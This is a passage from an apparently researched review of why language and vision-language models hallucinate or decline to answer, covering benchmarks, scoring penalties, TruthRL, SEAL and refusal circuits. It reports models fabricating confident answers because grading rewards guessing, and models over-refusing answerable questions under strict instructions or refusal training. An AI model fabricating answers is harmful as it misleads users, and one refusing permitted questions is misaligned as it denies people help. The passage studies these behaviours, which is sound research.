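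The model could detect a mismatch between image and question to some extent, but without training it could not use that ability reliably. A simple classifier using the original Qwen model's internal state ranked a valid input above an invalid one 83% of the time. Asking the model whether the image supported the question before letting it answer cut mirages to 0.8%, but the model then declined 71.4% of the questions that came with the right image.

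### Declining when the evidence falls short

Models also answer questions that a valid image cannot settle. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) gave 28 models 12,158 such questions. Some asked about causes or events outside the picture, and others assumed something that the image contradicted, used vague descriptions or asked for subjective judgements. The models declined 21.3% of them on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B. These two models are similarly large, so size was a poor predictor of how often a model declined.

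The average makes models look worse than they would on a random set of unanswerable questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. A third of the questions are also subjective. One is whether a scene evokes "the interconnectedness of all living beings", and a model that offers an opinion on that isn't really hallucinating.

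Fine-tuning on examples of honest refusals raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9%. Its score on MMMU, a general benchmark of answerable questions, fell by only a point, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But the quality of its stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, which suggests that it had learned to refuse more than to explain what was missing. This fine-tuning also used the likelihood loss, which is further evidence that a model trained this way can learn to decline to answer if given suitable examples.

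In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,775 questions and told them to rely only on the retrieved documents or images they were given. Sometimes the models received the correct evidence, and sometimes they received only misleading evidence. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Correct, given correct evidence | Declined, given correct evidence | Declined, given misleading evidence | Wrong, given misleading evidence |
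|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.1% | 14.3% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 26.3% | 76.1% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.1% | 41.7% | 88.3% | 11.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 42.6% | 47.1% | 83.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.0% | 5.1% | 13.7% | 83.9% |

Claude Opus 4 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 when the evidence was misleading, but it was not clearly better at distinguishing correct from misleading evidence. Both models declined to answer about 47 percentage points more often with misleading evidence than with correct evidence, and Claude declined more often than GPT-5 with both kinds. Qwen's gap was only 9 points, so it hardly distinguished between the two kinds of evidence.

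GPT-5 declined to answer 1.5% of the questions when it had no retrieved evidence, compared with 61.2% when it had misleading evidence. It had no more information about the answers when the evidence was missing, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain why it answered so much more often. The instruction to rely on the evidence may have led it to decline only when there was evidence to check.

Stricter instructions made models decline more often, but sometimes when they should have answered. When Moratelli and colleagues told Mistral Small 3.1 to refuse unless the evidence fully supported an answer, it declined 98.2% of the questions with misleading evidence, up from 57.6% without that instruction. When correct and misleading evidence appeared together, its accuracy fell from 57.7% to 9.2%. Claude Opus 4 changed much less. Its refusal rate with misleading evidence rose from 87.5% to 92.2%, and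 its accuracy with mixed evidence fell from 37.7% to 32.0%.

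## Why language models answer when they should say they do not know

Text-only models also answer questions they do not know the answer to, and how often they do so can change while their knowledge stays the same. For example, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question in SimpleQA when it was instructed to guess.

Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that likelihood training teaches a model to decline about as often as its training text does in similar contexts, and people seldom write "I don't know" where a text calls for a fact. The second is that developers train and select models with tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining. The third is that an internal mechanism makes an assistant decline by default, and a familiar name turns it off. All three could be true at once, but they differ on which changes to training would restore refusals.

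### Declining as often as the training text does

A calibrated model reproduces the rate of abstention in its training text, but decoding can change how often it abstains. Suppose 5% of the replies to birthday questions are "I don't know" and the rest start with a month. A model that samples its replies declines one question in 20. Under greedy decoding it never declines, because the twelve months average about 8% each and the most likely first word is therefore always a month.

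The forward KL also penalizes a model for losing refusals. If the model in this example cut its refusals from 5% to 0.1%, its forward KL would rise by about 0.15 nats, and if it never refused, its forward KL would be infinite. Likelihood training should therefore preserve whatever refusals its data contain. A reward for correct answers has no such penalty, so training on it should remove refusals.

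*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first half of this prediction with two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models declined to answer about 15% of the questions in four benchmarks before further training, and none after likelihood fine-tuning on questions that all came with answers.

The researchers then used a method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if none was correct. After training with the same loss on the new labels, Llama declined 47% of the test questions and Qwen declined 79%.

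### Why a guess beats a blank

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a guess has a probability p of being correct, then

expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score for abstaining = 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p, the probability that the guess is correct, is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that, as long as one of the possible answers is correct, some guess beats abstaining whatever probabilities the model assigns to those answers, because at least one of them must have a positive probability.

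A penalty for errors changes the decision. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing is worthwhile only when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p(1 + L) > L, or p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t. The thresholds for four penalties are below, with the expected scores of guesses at three levels of confidence.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
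| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining. With a threshold of 75%, abstaining scores 0.75 and a guess scores p on average, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, o4-mini gave two more correct answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made 49 more errors. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.04 points per error, and any larger penalty puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, while a model that never answered would score 0.

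Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. It uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Unhelpful replies get 3 or 4 points and fair replies with some hallucinations get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a made-up answer.

The proof doesn't show that real models learned to guess this way, since developers may never train on the benchmarks directly. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores still guide the choice of data, architectures and training methods. This is plausible but hard to measure from outside a company.

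### Stating the penalty in the question

The same paper proposes "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule into the question. In February 2026, the researchers tried them on four frontier models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see whether a simple safeguard against hallucination would raise or lower a model's score. With this safeguard, the model answers twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one; otherwise it replies "I don't know".

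In the table, the first figure in each cell is the average score without the safeguard and the second is the score with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
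| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard cut accuracy for all four models when the question did not mention scoring, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard helped every model at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

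When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining cannot improve the score, so the safeguard has the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The gain in the no-penalty column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that abstaining helps.

Without the safeguard, stating a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, so the models did adjust to the rule, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Leaderboards that reward guessing can't fully explain this, because the question itself stated a penalty for wrong answers. The models must also have overestimated their chances of being correct, or failed to act on a sound estimate.

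These scores also give fairly recent error rates. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from the accuracy leaves the share of wrong answers. The results for plain questions, accurate to a point or two because of rounding, are:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
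| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors because it answered the most questions correctly, and it hardly ever declined to answer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about half as many correctly but made nearly as few errors, because it declined a third of the questions. SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, so error rates should be lower in everyday use. Developers have released newer models since February.

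### What a reward for correct answers does

Reinforcement training tests the grading account more directly, because its scores change the model. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. They also had another model, o3-mini, edit problems to make them unsolvable.

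In one such problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving numbers that average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the integers start at 1. Without that detail, the erased number has many possible values, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

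Reinforcement training cut refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases, and the rates were already low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point.

| Model | Unanswerable problems declined, standard training | With 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on GSM8K, standard training | With 10% unanswerable |
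|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% | 80% |

Adding unanswerable problems to reinforcement training made three of the models decline far more often than they had before any such training, so the added problems did more than reverse the drop in refusals that reinforcement training had caused. The smallest model barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. At 50%, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from 36% to 25%.

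*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in models that other developers had released. It has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. Larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

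The two reasoning models, s1.1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1, learned by imitating written-out reasoning under the ordinary likelihood loss, so rewards do not directly explain this drop. But the reasoning they imitated came from a model that had itself gone through reinforcement training. A habit created by a reward can apparently pass to another model through likelihood training, like any other pattern in the data.

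The effect of each training stage is easier to see in Tülu 3, because its developers released a copy of the model after each one. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made it abstain more often when it should. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made it abstain less often. Supervised fine-tuning also sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training set contained few such questions. Supervised fine-tuning uses the likelihood loss, so training with that loss increased abstention on some kinds of questions and reduced it on others.

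### Paying a model to abstain

Wei and colleagues kept the reinforcement method fixed and changed only the reward. Their method samples a group of responses to each question and compares each one with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage (a reward above their group's average) more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Under a binary reward, a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns −1. If a group consists of an abstention and a false answer, both earn −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstention's reward falls below the average. This reward can therefore make abstentions less likely but never more likely.

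TruthRL gives abstentions a reward of 0 instead. In the group of two, the mean is now −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the false answer −1. In a larger group, the mean is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1.

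The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's averages on the four benchmarks, without access to retrieved documents. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Likelihood, answers only | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Likelihood, "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
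| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in this literature for the grading account. Both use the same model and training algorithm, and scoring abstentions 0 instead of −1 raised refusals from none to nearly half. Compared with the binary reward, TruthRL reduced correct answers by 5.7 points and wrong answers by 42.8 points.

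TruthRL also taught Llama when to decline better than R-Tuning, which uses likelihood training on "I don't know" labels. The two versions of Llama declined almost equally often, but the TruthRL version's rate of correct answers was 11 points higher and its rate of wrong answers 13 points lower. This may be because R-Tuning labels the questions the model cannot answer before training, while TruthRL's reward depends on the model's current responses throughout training.

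Before any of this training, Llama could already distinguish, to some extent, questions it could answer from those it could not. When Wei and colleagues sampled several responses to a question and took a majority vote, using more samples increased correct answers and abstentions and reduced errors. Fine-tuning on answers alone removed nearly all the abstentions, as did training with the binary reward.

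### A likelihood loss with room to abstain

A reward isn't the only way to make refusals track a model's knowledge. SEAL, the method of Huang and colleagues that adds a reject token to the vocabulary, stays close to ordinary likelihood training but changes the target when the model prefers a different token from the one in the training text. It moves a share α of the target to the reject token:

α = 0.5 × [1 − q(correct token) / q(most probable token)]

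loss = −(1 − α) ln q(correct token) − α ln q(reject)

Suppose the training text reads "The first person to walk on the moon was Neil Armstrong", and the model gives "Yuri" a probability of 0.60 and "Neil" 0.15. Then α = 0.5 × (1 − 0.15/0.60) = 0.375. Ordinary likelihood training would push the probability of "Neil" towards 1, while SEAL pushes it towards 0.625 and that of the reject token towards 0.375. As the model learns the fact and "Neil" becomes its first choice, α falls to zero and the ordinary loss returns. SEAL then adds a term, −ln [1 − q(reject)], to discourage needless rejection.

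SEAL identifies gaps in a model's knowledge token by token during training. On 500 questions about little-known subjects, the reject token was among the model's three most probable next tokens for 77.8% of the questions the model could not answer. The token's probability was below 0.1 for 75.2% of the questions it could answer.

The token is mainly used in a beam search with eight candidates, which penalises continuations that the model gives a high chance of rejection. In this use, the token never appears in the output. On PopQA, a set of questions about such subjects, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 36.3% with SEAL's loss and greedy decoding, and 39.0% when the special search was added. More than half of the gain came from the loss. In longer answers, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of supported claims in biographies from 33.1% to 25.0%, and SEAL brought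 it back only to 29.8%.

The token can also trigger a refusal. If the model produces it, the program discards the unfinished answer and the model writes "I am not sure" instead. Raising the 0.5 in the formula made the model decline more of the questions it could not answer, but lowered its accuracy somewhat on those it could. SEAL did better than R-Tuning on both measures.

A weakness of the formula is that it reacts to any token the model did not predict, even when no fact is in doubt. If the text has "film" where the model would have written "movie", part of the target still moves to the reject token.

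### A default that a familiar name switches off

SEAL and TruthRL work only if a model can distinguish, to some extent, what it knows from what it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found an internal signal of this distinction in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for the signal with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into many components, few of which are active at once.

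One component was active almost only on names familiar to the model, and another almost only on unfamiliar names. The second responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Both components showed this pattern across all four kinds of name.

The researchers found these components in the base model and then altered them in the chat model. Strengthening the unknown-name component made the 2-billion-parameter version decline nearly every question, including one about a famous player. Removing it from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name component led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The artificial signal was also about twice as strong as the model's whole internal state at that point, so the experiment is better evidence that the components can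 change the model's answers than of how much they normally do so.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. Components that promote declining to answer are active by default whenever a user asks the assistant a question, and components for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and replies that it has no record of him. When researchers strengthened the familiar-name components, the model also named a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

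The suppression can happen when a name is familiar but the fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a well-known paper that he did not write. Weakening the components that respond to familiar names eventually made the model decline to answer. OpenAI's researchers give a related example using Māori. A small model with no knowledge of the language can simply answer "I don't know", but one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

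These findings are evidence that likelihood training can teach a model to distinguish what it knows from what it does not, as the Gemma base model had learned to do from predicting text. Making this distinction lowers the loss, because a model predicts best by spreading its probability over many sports after an unfamiliar name and putting nearly all of it on one sport after "Michael Jordan". Pretraining data seldom includes text in which an unfamiliar name leads to "I don't know", but post-training can add that link.

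Later training can also leave only a weak link between detecting that a question is unanswerable and declining to answer it. *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning models often express doubt while working through an unanswerable question, then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models detect internally that a problem has no solution, yet don't decline to answer.

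### Declining too often

A model can also decline questions it could have answered. After likelihood training on "I don't know" labels, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 32.1% to 19.9%. Fine-tuning on answers alone lowered it to 24.8%, so only some of the loss is false abstention. Qwen's share fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, but only to 21.3% with fine-tuning on answers alone, so nearly all of its loss came with the "I don't know" labels.

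Likelihood training and greedy decoding could together produce this result. Suppose the model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and 60% of them are labeled "I don't know". The best fit gives that reply a probability of 60%, so under greedy decoding the model declines the whole group, including the 40% with answers. If the share were 40%, the model would decline none of them. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

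False abstention is easy to miss if a test lacks answerable questions of the kind the model might wrongly decline. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with 10% unanswerable mathematics problems, and the share of unanswerable factual questions it declined in one set rose from 1% to 94%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable questions were mathematical, so the model may also have begun to decline answerable factual questions without the test showing it. Their check also suggests that about 13% of the edited, supposedly unanswerable problems were faulty. If so, training sometimes rewarded the model for declining a problem it could have solved.

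When the models in *AbstentionBench* abstained, they were usually right to. It is less clear whether Claude Opus 4.5 was right to decline questions on SimpleQA. An instruction to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so if it then answered every question, it got a little over a quarter of the previously declined ones right. With no penalty for errors, declining them lowered its score by 9 points. If each error instead subtracts as much as a correct answer adds, declining was the better policy, because answering would have added about 9 points for correct answers and subtracted about 24 for wrong ones.

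Likelihood training raises or lowers a model's refusal rate towards the rate in its training examples. It made Qwen decline 79% of its questions, which is evidence that the loss itself does not make models reluctant to decline. A reward that treats abstentions as errors, however, pushes the refusal rate towards zero regardless of the examples.

Models can be reluctant to decline even without such a reward. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) suspect that reinforcement training for helpfulness encourages fabrication. But some of the models that failed all of their refusal tests were LLaVA versions built on Vicuna, which had no reinforcement training. Those models had learned from examples that nearly always contain an answer.
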